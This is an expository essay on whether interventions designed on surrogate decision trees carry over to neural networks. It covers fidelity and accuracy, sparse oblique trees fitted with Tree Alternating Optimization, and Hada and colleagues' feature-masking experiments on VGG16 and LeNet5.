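# Whether Surrogate Decision Trees Can Validate Interventions on Neural Networks

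## Surrogate decision trees, fidelity and interventions

A surrogate decision tree is a small decision tree that imitates a larger model, usually a neural network too complicated to read. Researchers first built such trees to explain networks, but some now use them to change what a network does. They find the internal signals that the tree's decisions depend on, alter those signals in the network, and expect the network to respond as the tree does. They expect this because the tree and the network agree on ordinary data. The question is whether that agreement justifies the expectation.

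### Trees and networks

A decision tree assigns a case to a class through a series of tests. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives an invented example for diagnosing heart disease. The first test, at the root, checks whether the patient's resting electrocardiogram is normal, is abnormal or shows hypertrophy. One of the three branches leads to a test of whether cholesterol is above 200, another to a test of the patient's sex. Each point with a test is an internal node, and the test splits the cases that reach it into groups. Every path ends in a leaf, which holds only a class, "disease" or "okay". A new patient starts at the root, follows the branch that matches each test result, and receives the class of the leaf they reach.

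In the most common kind of tree, each test compares one quantity with a threshold. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, write such a test as x_i ≤ t, where x_i is the i-th number describing the case. The route to a leaf is then a list of conditions joined by "and", which is why people find small trees easy to read. The sparse oblique trees in the central case below instead test a weighted sum of a few quantities. Learning algorithms usually grow a tree from the root down. At each node they pick the split that best separates the classes among the training examples that reach it.

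A neural network also turns a list of numbers into a class, but by arithmetic spread over many simple units. The units stand in layers, and each holds a number, its activation. The first layer holds the case itself, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image. A unit i in a later layer takes the activations a_j of the units that feed it, multiplies each by a weight w_ij, and adds the products to a constant θ_i:

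net input of unit i = Σ_j w_ij a_j + θ_i

Each unit then passes its weighted sum through a fixed function, often the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the scores fit the labelled examples. Craven explains that a trained network is hard for people to understand because units in the middle layers rarely correspond to anything with a name in the problem domain, and inspecting them seldom reveals which inputs matter or how they interact.

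Since the layers run in order, an analyst can cut the network between any two of them. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, the central case here, write the whole network as

f(x) = g(F(x))

where F is everything up to the chosen layer and g is everything after it. The activations at the cut, z = F(x), are the features, and g is the head, which turns features into a class. Their smaller network, LeNet5, reads handwritten digits. Its first four layers make up F, its last two make up g, and z is a list of 800 numbers. Their larger one, VGG16, classifies photographs, and there z has 8,192 numbers.

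The analyst chooses where to cut the network into features and head. Nobody trained these networks with that division in mind, and Hada and colleagues note that some architectures blur it. Moving the cut changes what a surrogate has to imitate. If the cut is at the input, F does nothing and the tree must imitate the entire network. If the cut is further in, a tree T that takes z and returns a class imitates only the head. Such a tree relates internal features to classes but does not show how pixels became features.

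### Fitting the tree

The usual recipe is the teacher-student method. Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019), in *Concept Tree*, give it in two steps: train the opaque model on the true labels, then train the tree on that model's predictions. The network is the teacher and the tree is the student. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, put the general aim as a minimisation. With T for the surrogate and f for the teacher, it reads

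minimise L(T, f) + λR(T)

L measures how much the surrogate differs from the teacher, R measures how complex the surrogate is, and λ sets how much difference the analyst will accept to get a simpler surrogate.

The method goes back to TREPAN, a mid-1990s algorithm that Craven and Shavlik described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN treats the trained network as an oracle that can classify any case, including cases that appear in no dataset. The lower nodes of a decision tree see few training examples and so get poor splits. TREPAN solves this by generating extra cases that satisfy all the conditions on the way to a node and having the network label them. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing any split. It expands the node where growth should help most, which is the one with the largest product of two numbers: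 the estimated share of cases that reach the node and the share of those on which tree and network disagree.

Hada and colleagues train their trees on the true labels instead of the network's predictions. They call the two procedures equivalent because their networks make almost no errors on the training data (0.2% for VGG16). This is a fair argument for fitting the trees, since the two sets of labels nearly coincide on the training images. They differ more on new images, because VGG16 misclassifies 6.79% of its test images.

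### Observational fidelity and accuracy

How good is the imitation? For classes, the standard measure is the share of cases on which surrogate and network give the same output. Bastani and colleagues compute it on a held-out test set, meaning cases that played no part in fitting the tree:

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[T(x) = f(x)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they differ. For a tree that imitates only the head, we compare T(z) with g(z), where z = F(x) for each test case x. We call this measure observational fidelity because it compares the two models on cases as they come, without altering anything. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, also distinguishes observational agreement from causal and structural agreement.

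When the outputs are scores instead of classes, exact matches are too much to ask, and researchers often report R squared, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) does:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − T(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

where m is the network's average score. Suppose a network gives four cases the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and a tree with two leaves gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The squared differences add up to 0.04, the network's own spread around its mean of 0.5 adds up to 0.40, and R² is 0.90. A value of 1 means perfect imitation. A value of 0 means the surrogate does no better than repeating the network's average every time.

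Neither measure involves the truth. Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model gives the correct label, and a surrogate can gain in accuracy while it loses fidelity. Take ten patients and two trees:

| Patients | Truth | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | disease | disease | disease | disease |
| 5 | disease | healthy | healthy | disease |
| 6 | healthy | disease | disease | healthy |
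| 7–9 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 10 | healthy | healthy | disease | healthy |
| Accuracy | | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fidelity to the network | | | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Tree B diagnoses patients more accurately, but Tree A is the better guide to the network because it reproduces the network's two mistakes. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, describes this conflict in general terms. Wherever the network is wrong, a surrogate cannot be both accurate and faithful to the network. He concludes that people who want a good readable classifier should ignore fidelity, and that people who want to understand a particular network should ignore accuracy. Anyone planning to intervene on a network belongs to the second group.

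The gap also appears in real data. On a heart-disease dataset, Craven and Shavlik found that TREPAN's tree classified 81.8% of test cases correctly and agreed with its network on 94.1%. On a task of recognising promoters, a type of DNA sequence, the tree's accuracy (87.6%) was slightly higher than its fidelity to the network (85.7%). In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict quantities and found surrogates with high R² that predicted the data worse than a plain linear model fitted directly to the data.

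Two similar accuracy figures therefore do not determine fidelity. The tree that Hada and colleagues chose for VGG16 errs on 7.90% of test images, against the network's 6.79%, and they take this closeness as a reason to expect the tree to mimic the network well. With these error rates, the tree and network could disagree on as few as 1.11% of the images, if the tree repeats all the network's errors, or as many as 14.69%, if they never err on the same image. The paper also includes a table of the network's classes against the tree's, which shows directly how often they disagree.

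Fidelity also depends on which inputs it is measured on. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) defines it as agreement under a stated distribution of inputs. In a small experiment, Burger fitted logistic regressions as surrogates around each of 50 points near a network's decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the surrogates' predicted probabilities and the network's was 0.0536 across the whole neighbourhood of each point, but 0.1094, about twice as large, close to the points the surrogates were supposed to explain.

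Vidal and Ferry distinguish approximate surrogates, which agree with the teacher on a finite set of cases, from exact surrogates, which provably equal it on every possible input. Exact surrogates exist for some models. For example, an algorithm can compile a forest of decision trees into one tree with identical behaviour, though the problem is computationally hard. TREPAN's trees and those of Hada and colleagues are approximate.

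### Two kinds of intervention

Intervening on a network means deliberately changing part of its computation and letting the rest run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain of equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), and defines an intervention as a change to one or more of them. For example, setting a single unit in H₂ to zero overrides the equation that determined that unit, and f₃ then computes Y using that zero.

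One kind of intervention changes the input. The analyst replaces x with some x′, such as the same loan application with a higher income, and the network recomputes everything from x′. Vidal and Ferry survey methods for finding counterfactual explanations, the smallest such changes that would flip a decision. Even if x′ is odd, the resulting features are still F(x′), which the network produced from an input.

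The other kind of intervention leaves the input alone and changes activations inside the network. The network computes z = F(x) as usual, the analyst overwrites some of the numbers in z, and the head runs on the altered z. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the usual replacements: zero, the unit's average over a dataset, or the value the unit takes on a different input. The masks of Hada and colleagues are interventions of this kind. They multiply chosen features by zero or one, sometimes add small constants, and leave all the weights unchanged. The altered z might not equal F(x) for any input x.

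Where the analyst cuts the network determines which of these interventions a tree can inform. A TREPAN tree takes the raw input, so it can inform changes to the input but not to hidden units. A tree fitted to features can inform changes to those hidden units. Suppose one of its nodes tests whether feature 7 exceeds 2, with "lion" above the threshold and "tiger cat" below. Setting feature 7 to zero sends every case that reaches this node to "tiger cat". Anyone can confirm this by looking at the tree, but not by looking at the head, where feature 7 enters many weighted sums together with thousands of other features.

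### The inference from tree to network

The attraction of the method is that an analyst can work out an intervention on the tree, where its effect is plain, and then carry it over to the network, where it is not. Written out for a change m to the features, the reasoning goes:

1. On ordinary cases, the tree agrees with the network: T(z) = g(z) for nearly all z = F(x).
2. The intervention works in the tree: T(m(z)) is the intended class.
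3. Therefore the intervention should work in the network: g(m(z)) will be the intended class too, at least in most cases.

Hada and colleagues say they can guarantee a mask's effect in the tree under certain assumptions. They can guarantee nothing in the masked network, but they write that "we can reasonably expect similar results if the tree is a good mimic". Bastani and colleagues had earlier made the broader claim that an extracted tree mirrors the opaque model's computation as long as it approximates the model well. If that were true in a strong sense, it would be unsurprising for an intervention on the tree to carry over to the network.

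The first premise is about the features the network produces, z, while the second premise and the conclusion are about the altered features, m(z). The argument therefore needs the further assumption that agreement on z is good evidence of agreement on m(z), which its users seldom state. Agreement on m(z) is called interventional fidelity, and experimenters can measure it separately. The argument has the same form for an intervention on the input, with x and x′ in place of z and m(z).

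The converse question, easily confused with this one, is whether an intervention's success on the network confirms the tree as an account of how the network reaches its decisions. The numbered argument runs in the other direction, using the tree's agreement with the network as evidence that the intervention will succeed. The converse question matters to a researcher who wants to know why the network outputs "lion", but not to an engineer who only wants it to stop doing so. Both questions matter for Hada and colleagues' work, since they use the tree to design their masks and say they manipulated the features to illustrate how such trees yield information about the network's inner workings.

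## How a sparse tree is fitted to a network and turned into an intervention

Hada and colleagues fit a tree to the features z of a trained network, then use the tree's weights to choose which features to switch off. How the tree is fitted therefore determines which parts of the network the intervention affects.

### Sparse oblique trees

A tree that tests one feature at a time copes badly with network features, because there are thousands of them and many are correlated. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum instead. At node i, the rule is

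go right if w_i·z + b_i ≥ 0, otherwise go left

where w_i·z multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and b_i is a constant called the bias. One-feature tests can only cut the space of features parallel to its axes, so they have to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, illustrate this on a small two-dimensional dataset. The one-feature tree has 15 leaves and an error of 4%, while the oblique tree has 5 leaves and an error of 2%.

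The difference is much larger on real features. Hada and colleagues ran CART, the standard algorithm for growing one-feature trees, on the 8,192 features of VGG16. The resulting tree had 1,381 nodes and misclassified 21.2% of the test images, while their oblique tree had 39 nodes and misclassified 7.90%.

An oblique tree with a weight on every feature would be small but unreadable, since each node would sum 8,192 terms. In a sparse oblique tree, most weights are exactly zero, so each node depends on a limited group of features.

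### The objective

The fitting procedure looks for the node weights, biases and leaf labels that minimise

E = Σ_n L(y_n, T(z_n)) + λ Σ_i ‖w_i‖₁

The first sum runs over the training cases and measures how badly the tree classifies them. In the simplest version, L is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a correct one. The second sum runs over the decision nodes. ‖w_i‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights at node i, and λ is the penalty per unit of weight. This penalty is the same for small weights as for large ones, so a weight that barely improves the classification adds more penalty than it removes in loss at any size, and it is exactly zero at the minimum.

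The labels y_n are the true classes. Hada and colleagues treat them as equivalent to the networks' outputs because the networks make so few training errors (LeNet5 makes only about 3 in 60,000). Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán use the network's outputs instead, and they also expect the choice to make little difference in practice. But that depends on the network. Theirs, which classifies small pictures of clothes, seems to misclassify about 4% of the training images, so the two sets of labels differ more.

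### Tree Alternating Optimization

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This does not work directly on a tree, because a slight change to a node's weights usually moves no training case to the other branch, so the number of errors stays the same and the gradient is zero. CART and similar algorithms avoid the problem by growing the tree from the root, one split at a time, but they never revise earlier splits.

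In 2018, Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali proposed a different approach, Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*. The algorithm starts with a complete tree, whose weights can be random, and repeatedly improves each node while holding others fixed. For VGG16, Hada and colleagues started with a random 127-node tree of depth 6 and made 40 passes over it.

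TAO is practical because many nodes can be improved independently. Each training case follows a single path from the root to a leaf. If neither of two nodes i and j lies below the other, no case passes through both. The loss is a sum over cases and the penalty is a sum over nodes, so with all the other nodes fixed, the objective splits:

E(θ_i, θ_j) = E_i(θ_i) + E_j(θ_j) + constant

where θ_i stands for the parameters of node i. The best choice at i does not depend on the choice at j. This is true of all nodes at the same depth, so TAO can optimise a whole level at once, and it works upwards from the leaves to the root. It would not be true of a node and its own descendant, because changing the upper node changes which cases arrive at the lower one.

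A small problem remains at each node. For a leaf, the exact optimum is to predict the most common class among the cases that reach it.

While the algorithm fits a decision node, it holds the subtrees below fixed, so it can check how each case would be classified on either branch. Suppose a photograph of a lion reaches the node, and the left branch would end in "tiger cat" and the right branch in "lion". The algorithm labels the photograph "right", and this label is called a pseudolabel. If both branches would end in "lion", or neither would, the node cannot affect whether the case is classified correctly, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali drop the photograph from the node's problem. The remaining problem is an ordinary two-class classification task, which is to find a weighted sum that separates the "left" cases from the "right" ones, with a penalty on the weights set by λ.

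Finding the weights with the fewest errors is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Hada and colleagues replace the error count with the smoother loss used in logistic regression, a standard linear classifier that existing software fits quickly. This weakens the guarantee that each step lowers the objective. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán explain that the guarantee holds if the algorithm accepts new weights only when they improve the node's original problem, but they find this check is often unnecessary.

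The improvement over greedy growing can be large. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali ran TAO on an oblique tree that CART had grown on images of handwritten digits. The test error fell from 11.03% to 5.66%, and the number of decision nodes fell from 410 to 230. The tree shrinks because the algorithm ends by removing or merging branches that have no training cases or cases of only one class. The penalty can also push all of a node's weights to zero, which makes the node redundant because every case then takes the same branch.

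TAO finds only a local optimum, a tree that no single step can improve, and this tree is not guaranteed to be close to the best possible one. Hada and colleagues accept that the same network could yield very different trees, and therefore different masks. Newer methods may fit better. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) call TAO state-of-the-art for oblique trees, but they beat it on every classification dataset they tried. They did this by rewriting the tree as an equivalent ReLU network and training that network with gradient descent. The masks described below use only the tree's final weights, so they would work the same way with a tree from another algorithm, provided its weights were sparse and its biases close to zero.

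### Choosing λ

With λ at zero, nothing pushes the weights towards zero. With a large enough λ, every weight vanishes and no tree is left. Hada and colleagues fit trees at many values in between and look for one that is nearly as accurate as the best and as sparse as possible. These are three of their trees for VGG16:

| λ | Nodes | Features used, of 8,192 | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
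| 0.01 | 51 | 4,423 | 0% | 7.62% |
| 1 | 39 | 1,366 | 0% | 7.90% |
| 33 | 31 | 408 | 1.79% | 9.56% |

They built their masks from the tree at λ = 1. Compared with the most accurate tree, it misclassifies about nine more of the 3,200 test images and uses less than a third as many features. This is a sensible trade for a readable tree. But the objective and the choice of λ both depend only on features the network computed from real images, not on masked features, so the fitting does not favour a tree that agrees with the network after an intervention.

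The penalty also makes some nodes sparser than others. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán point out that the effective penalty per case is λ/N_i at a node reached by N_i cases. Every case reaches the root, so the root has the smallest penalty per case and keeps the most weights. They correct this by multiplying the penalty at each node by N_i^α, where α = 0 gives ordinary TAO and α = 1 makes the penalty per case the same at every node. In two of their trees on 400 features, fitted with different values of λ, the root used 341 features at α = −0.25 and 122 at α = 1. A sparser root is useful for interventions because a mask that steers cases towards a leaf usually has to control the root too.

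### Masking one node

A mask changes the features z into

μ(z) = μ× ⊙ z + μ⁺

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, μ× holds the zeros and ones, and μ⁺ holds the small constants, many of them zero.

To control a single node, Hada and colleagues sort the features by the sign of their weight there. Write S₊ for the features with positive weights, S₋ for those with negative weights and S₀ for those with zero weight. The features in S₀ contribute nothing, so the weighted sum is

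w·z = w₊·z₊ + w₋·z₋

If no feature is negative and the node's bias is zero, the first term is at least zero, the second is at most zero, and the node compares their total with zero. If the mask switches off S₋, only the first term remains, so the total is at least zero and every case goes right. If the mask switches off S₊, only the second term remains, so the total is at most zero and cases go left.

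The exception is a case where every feature in S₋ is already zero. The total is then exactly zero, and the rule "right if at least 0" sends the case right instead of left. In a shorter 2024 version of the paper, Hada and colleagues write the total in the leftward case as strictly below zero, which is true only if at least one feature in S₋ is active. The constants in μ⁺ fix this by adding a small positive number to each feature in S₋, which makes the total negative for every case. The argument depends on no other fact about the case, so it covers every image, including images that weren't used to fit the tree.

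The first assumption holds for any layer that ends in a ReLU, whose output is never negative, but it often fails inside transformers. A feature in S₊ with the value −2 would push a case left, so a mask that keeps it could fail to send cases right as intended.

Hada and colleagues report that the second assumption holds very well in their trees, where the biases are tiny compared with the weights. However, the 2024 version's drawing of the λ = 33 tree shows biases of −1.07 and −0.61 at two nodes, although the caption gives the bias as always zero. This does not undermine the masks, which came from the λ = 1 tree, but anyone reusing the method should check the biases first. With a bias of −1, switching off S₋ sends a case right only if w₊·z₊ is at least 1. Larger constants on S₊ would offset the bias but change the features more.

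### Steering a case along a path

To send cases to a particular leaf, the analyst needs a mask for each node on the path to it. The analyst must combine these into a single mask, because the mask changes the features only once, before the tree's first test. Hada and colleagues combine the node masks feature by feature, using an operation they call an extended AND. Each node mask has a 1 for a feature it keeps, a 0 for a feature it switches off, and a * for a feature in S₀, whose value makes no difference at that node. The combined entry is 0 if any node on the path has a 0, 1 if at least one node has a 1 and none has a 0, and * if every node has a *.

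A simple example is a tree with four features and two decision nodes. The root tests whether z₁ + z₂ − z₃ ≥ 0. If not, the case goes left to a leaf of class C. If so, it goes right to the second node, which assigns class B if 2z₄ − z₁ ≥ 0 and class A otherwise. For the case z = (1, 0, 3, 2), the sum at the root is 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, so the tree classifies it as C.

The case must go right at the root and left at the second node to reach A, or right at both to reach B.

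| | Mask for A | Mask for B |
|---|---|---|
| Root mask | right: (1, 1, 0, *) | right: (1, 1, 0, *) |
| Second node's mask | left: (1, *, *, 0) | right: (0, *, *, 1) |
| Combined mask | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Masked features | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| Sum at the root | 1, go right | 0, go right on a tie |
| Sum at the second node | −1, class A | 4, class B |

Both masks work, but the mask for B only just does. Feature 1 helps by pushing cases right at the root, but it also pushes them towards A at the second node, so the mask has to switch it off. Only feature 2 could then push this case right at the root, and its value is 0. The case lands exactly on the root's boundary and goes right only because the rule sends ties right.

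Adding 0.1 to the two features the mask keeps gives (0, 0.1, 0, 2.1). The sum is now 0.1 at the root and 4.2 at the second node, so the case reaches B without relying on a tie. The constants cannot push a case off the path, because the mask keeps only features that push the right way, or not at all, at every node along it. Hada and colleagues also add them because they think the network is more likely to assign the intended class to a case further from the tree's boundary. This is a reasonable guess, but the head's boundary may be somewhere else.

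Even in the tree, the mask for A may not work without the constants. It changes the case (0, 2, 3, 2) to (0, 2, 0, 0), whose sum at the second node is 0, and the tie sends the case to B. Adding 0.1 to features 1 and 2 makes the sum −0.1, so the case reaches A.

Adding constants does not always work. Suppose the root tested z₂ − z₁ ≥ 0 instead. To send cases right, the mask would have to switch off feature 1, the only feature that can push a case towards A at the second node. Every case would then tie at that node and end in B, and the method could not break the tie with a constant because it adds constants only to features it keeps. Hada and colleagues mention the extreme case, where the combined mask switches off every feature, and consider it unlikely with sparse weights. But the intervention can fail even if only one node loses all its useful features. This should also be uncommon when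 nodes share few features, and it is easy to check by running the masked cases through the tree.

### Three goals and their side effects

Hada and colleagues use masks for three main purposes.

**All to class k** sends every case to one class, using the path masks just described. Unless a node has no useful features left, the result is guaranteed in the tree, and there can be no side effects because the mask is supposed to change every case. The goal is also less demanding than it sounds, because, as Hada and colleagues note, the constants alone would achieve it in the tree, with all the original features discarded. An analyst could do the same to the network without a tree by replacing every image's features with those of one photograph that the network classifies as k.

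**None to class k** should move every case of class k to some other class without changing the class of any other case. The analyst masks the parent of each leaf of class k so that cases take the other branch, then combines these masks with the same extended AND. No case can then end in k, unless there is a tie that the constants cannot break. However, Hada and colleagues acknowledge that the tree cannot guarantee that the other cases keep their class, because a feature that the mask switches off may also matter at other nodes.

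The four-feature tree shows how this happens. To remove class A, the mask switches off feature 1, which sends cases to the right at the second node. The case (3, 0, 2, 4) has a sum of 1 at the root and 5 at the second node, so it belongs to B. Without feature 1, its sum at the root drops to −2, and it moves from B to C even though the mask was meant to remove A.

Removing class B affects the other classes much less, because it only requires switching off feature 4, which the root does not use. But the constant added to feature 1 slightly raises every sum at the root, so a case just below the root's boundary could cross it and change from C to A. Hada and colleagues argue that such effects are small in their trees because each mask switches off only a small share of the features.

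The same method can remove several classes at once by cutting off a subtree. In the example tree, sending every case to the left at the root removes both A and B.

**All class k₁ to class k₂** should turn one class into another and leave all other cases unchanged. It is possible only when the two classes have leaves with the same parent, and the mask is the node mask for that parent. Hada and colleagues do not repeat their warning about side effects here, but it applies equally, and the intended change can also fail. In the example, turning A into B means switching off feature 1 again. The case (3, 0, 2, 1) starts in A, with sums of 1 and −1. After the mask, its sum at the root is −2, so it goes to C and never reaches the node that would have sent it to B. Masking the root as well would send it to B, but would also send every case of class C there.

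An analyst can find all these failures before changing the network's features, by applying the mask to the training cases and running them through the tree. Finally, the analyst applies the same mask to the network's features and runs the head. The proof does not cover this step, because it relies on each feature pushing a case in a fixed direction at each node, which the analyst can read from the sign of a weight. In VGG16, the head passes the features through two layers of 4,096 units each before it computes the 16 class scores. A feature can raise a class's score through some of those units and lower it through others, and which effect is larger can depend on the other features. Hada and colleagues therefore had to test the masks on the networks, where most of them worked on most images.

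## What the tree's interventions did to two image classifiers

Hada and colleagues tested their masks on two trained networks that were already old, LeNet5 (1998) and VGG16 (mid-2010s). They published the work as a conference paper in 2021 and at full length in 2022 and 2023. It is still the main evidence that an intervention designed on a tree can carry over to a network.

### The networks and their trees

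VGG16's photographs came from 16 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each class, such as goldfish, lion, school bus or coral reef, has 1,000 training images and 200 test images. LeNet5's digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| | VGG16 | LeNet5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test images | 16,000 and 3,200 | 60,000 and 10,000 |
| Features at the cut | 8,192 | 800 |
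| Network's test error | 6.79% | 0.61% |
| Tree's test error | 7.90% | 1.67% |
| Nodes in the tree | 39 | 27 |
| Features the tree uses | 1,366 | 505 |
| Features a mask critically needs | about 200 | about 40 |

A mask therefore depends on only about 2% of VGG16's features, or 5% of LeNet5's.

Both trees come within about one percentage point of their network's test error. But the LeNet5 tree misclassifies 167 of the 10,000 test digits, nearly three times the network's 61. A less sparse tree misclassified 146, but Hada and colleagues considered the sparser one a good enough mimic.

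### How the masks fared

The researchers applied 38 masks to VGG16 and 25 to LeNet5. They ran every training and test image through the masked networks, so the results don't depend on a few hand-picked images.

They present the results as confusion matrices. Each row is a class that the network assigned before the mask, each column is a class that it assigned afterwards, and each entry is the share of the row's images that ended up in that column. Here is an invented example for a mask that should turn airliners into warplanes:

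| Before the mask | Airliner after | Warplane after | Lion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Warplane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lion | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The intervention's success rate was 95%, the share of airliner images that the classifier relabeled as warplanes. As a side effect, the classifier also relabeled 4% of lion images as warplanes.

**All to class k** worked best. Hada and colleagues tried it with each of the 16 kinds of photograph and each of the 10 digits as the target class, and each time the classifier assigned nearly every image to the target.

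This result is less impressive than it looks, because of the constants that the masks add. For one photograph, the researchers plot the average feature values before and after masking. The scale runs from 0 to 0.27 for the original photograph, from 1.12 to 1.26 under the mask for "Siberian husky", and from 1.32 to 1.37 under the mask for "bald eagle". Multiplying a feature by zero or one cannot increase it, so the constants seem to have been around 1, several times larger than the typical activation. If the other images were similar, the head received almost the same pattern of features whatever the image showed, so it is unsurprising that it gave almost the same answer every time. The tree still deserves some credit for choosing a pattern that the head classified as class k, for all 26 classes.

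**All class k₁ to class k₂** also worked well, but on easier cases. This goal requires the two classes to share a parent in the tree, and such classes tend to look alike. The six published VGG16 masks cover three pairs of classes in both directions: airliner and warplane, fire engine and school bus, container ship and speedboat. The LeNet5 masks turn 4 into 9, 9 into 4, 3 into 8, 8 into 3, and 1 into 7. These experiments don't show how hard it would be to turn one class into a very different one.

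The usual failure was a faint vertical bar in the column for k₂, which means that the mask also moved images from other classes into k₂, as happens to the lions in the invented example. This side effect was apparently small. Hada and colleagues describe the failure this way in their 2024 version. In their longer paper, they attribute the bar to images of class k₁ that were classified as something other than k₂, but those images would appear along the row for k₁.

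**None to class k** was the least reliable intervention. It worked better for some classes than for others, and some images stayed in class k even though the mask had switched off the features the tree used to put them there. The remaining features must have been enough for the head to classify those images as k.

The researchers write that the masks work for "most" images and that "a few" go astray, but they don't report how often each of these failures happened. The matrices show shares as colours from blue to yellow, and a reader cannot reliably tell 0.95 from 0.99 by colour. With 200 test images per class, that is the difference between ten failures and two. The researchers needed the exact counts to draw the matrices, so they could easily have added a table of success rates.

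The matrices also leave out the masked tree's predictions. Hada and colleagues explain that the masks would work perfectly on the tree by construction. This is true for All to class k, apart from ties, but masks for the other two goals can have side effects in the tree too. One of the LeNet5 masks, meant to turn 9 into 4, may even fail on some 9s in the tree. It acts at the node where the two digits are siblings, but the tree has a second leaf for 9 in another branch, and the mask isn't designed to redirect the 9s that reach that leaf. If the network also still classifies such a 9 as 9, the mask has failed, but the network's prediction matches the tree's. The matrices therefore show interventional fidelity only for All to class k, where the masked tree predicts k for every input.

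### How closely the trees agreed with the networks

The limits on how often VGG16 and its tree can disagree follow from a short calculation. Write e_f for the network's error rate, e_T for the tree's, b for the share of images that both misclassify, and c for the share that both misclassify but put in different wrong classes. The two models disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens on (e_f − b) + (e_T − b) of the images, and when they are wrong in different ways. In total:

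disagreement = e_f + e_T − 2b + c

Since c cannot be larger than b, disagreement is highest when b and c are both zero. It is lowest when b is at its maximum of 6.79% and c is zero. This gives the range of 1.11% to 14.69% mentioned earlier, or 36 to 470 of the 3,200 test images.

The same calculation gives much tighter limits in the other cases:

| Images | Network's error | Tree's error | Lowest disagreement | Highest disagreement |
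|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, training | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| VGG16, test | 6.79% | 7.90% | 1.11% | 14.69% |
| LeNet5, training | 0.005% | 1.28% | 1.27% | 1.29% |
| LeNet5, test | 0.61% | 1.67% | 1.06% | 2.28% |

On VGG16's training images, the tree makes no errors, so it disagrees with the network on exactly the images the network misclassifies. For LeNet5, the tree's and network's error rates are so low that observational fidelity must be at least 97.7% on the test digits. The range of possible fidelity is wide only for VGG16's test images.

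Hada and colleagues' confusion matrix compares the network's classes with the tree's. Each diagonal entry is the share of one class on which the two agree, and the average of these entries, weighted by class size, is the observational fidelity. The diagonal is bright yellow, and they conclude that the models make the same prediction for almost all images. An observational fidelity near 14.69% is therefore unlikely, although the colours don't give an exact figure.

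### The control experiments

In one control, Hada and colleagues switched off the 6,826 of VGG16's 8,192 features that have zero weight at every node of the tree. This cannot change the tree's output, and it barely changed the network's predictions. The result is good evidence that the 1,366 features the tree uses are sufficient, especially as the intervention removed 83% of the head's usual input. However, they do not report whether a random set of the same size would have done as well. They suspect that most of the other features are redundant because the network is much larger than its task requires. If so, the head may also be able to recognise a class without the features the tree uses for it, which would explain some of the failures of None to class k.

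They also repeated the experiment with five different sets of random starting weights for the tree and got very similar results, including similar masks. They did not repeat it with newly trained networks, and they acknowledge that a network trained from different initial weights might have different features and need different masks.

As another control, the researchers tested whether the network's features are special by multiplying the list of features by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the feature space. Each new feature is a mixture of many old ones, but no information is lost. An oblique tree without a sparsity penalty can undo the rotation with different weights, and it had the same error as before. With a penalty, the rotation changed the outcome. The tree kept using all 8,192 features over a wide range of λ, then abruptly became sparse at λ = 45, with 335 features and a test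 error of 11.3%.

They compare this with the much lower errors of their original trees and conclude that VGG16's features work in small groups tied to particular classes. The fairest comparison is with the original tree at λ = 33, which uses 408 features and has an error of 9.56%. That gap is 1.8 percentage points, or about 57 test images, which modestly supports their conclusion. Since they report no masks for the rotated features, this control is evidence about why sparse trees exist for VGG16, not about whether interventions transfer.

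### Masks from other surrogates

The researchers also built masks from two other surrogates of VGG16, the large CART tree (21.2% test error) and a sparse linear classifier (9.84%). The linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. It used about as few features as the oblique tree. All to class k failed with both surrogates, and with the linear classifier it failed for every class.

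The CART result fits the idea that a good mimic is needed, because the CART tree must disagree with the network on at least 14.4% of the test images. But it is a weak test of that idea, since CART usually compares each feature with a nonzero threshold, and so the argument from the signs of the weights that guarantees the masks in an oblique tree does not apply.

The linear classifier's error is only about two percentage points higher than the oblique tree's. By the same calculation, it disagrees with the network on between 3.05% and 16.63% of the test images. This range overlaps with the tree's, so the error rates do not establish which of the two mimics the network better. If similar accuracy were enough for an intervention to transfer, the linear classifier's masks should have worked for at least some classes.

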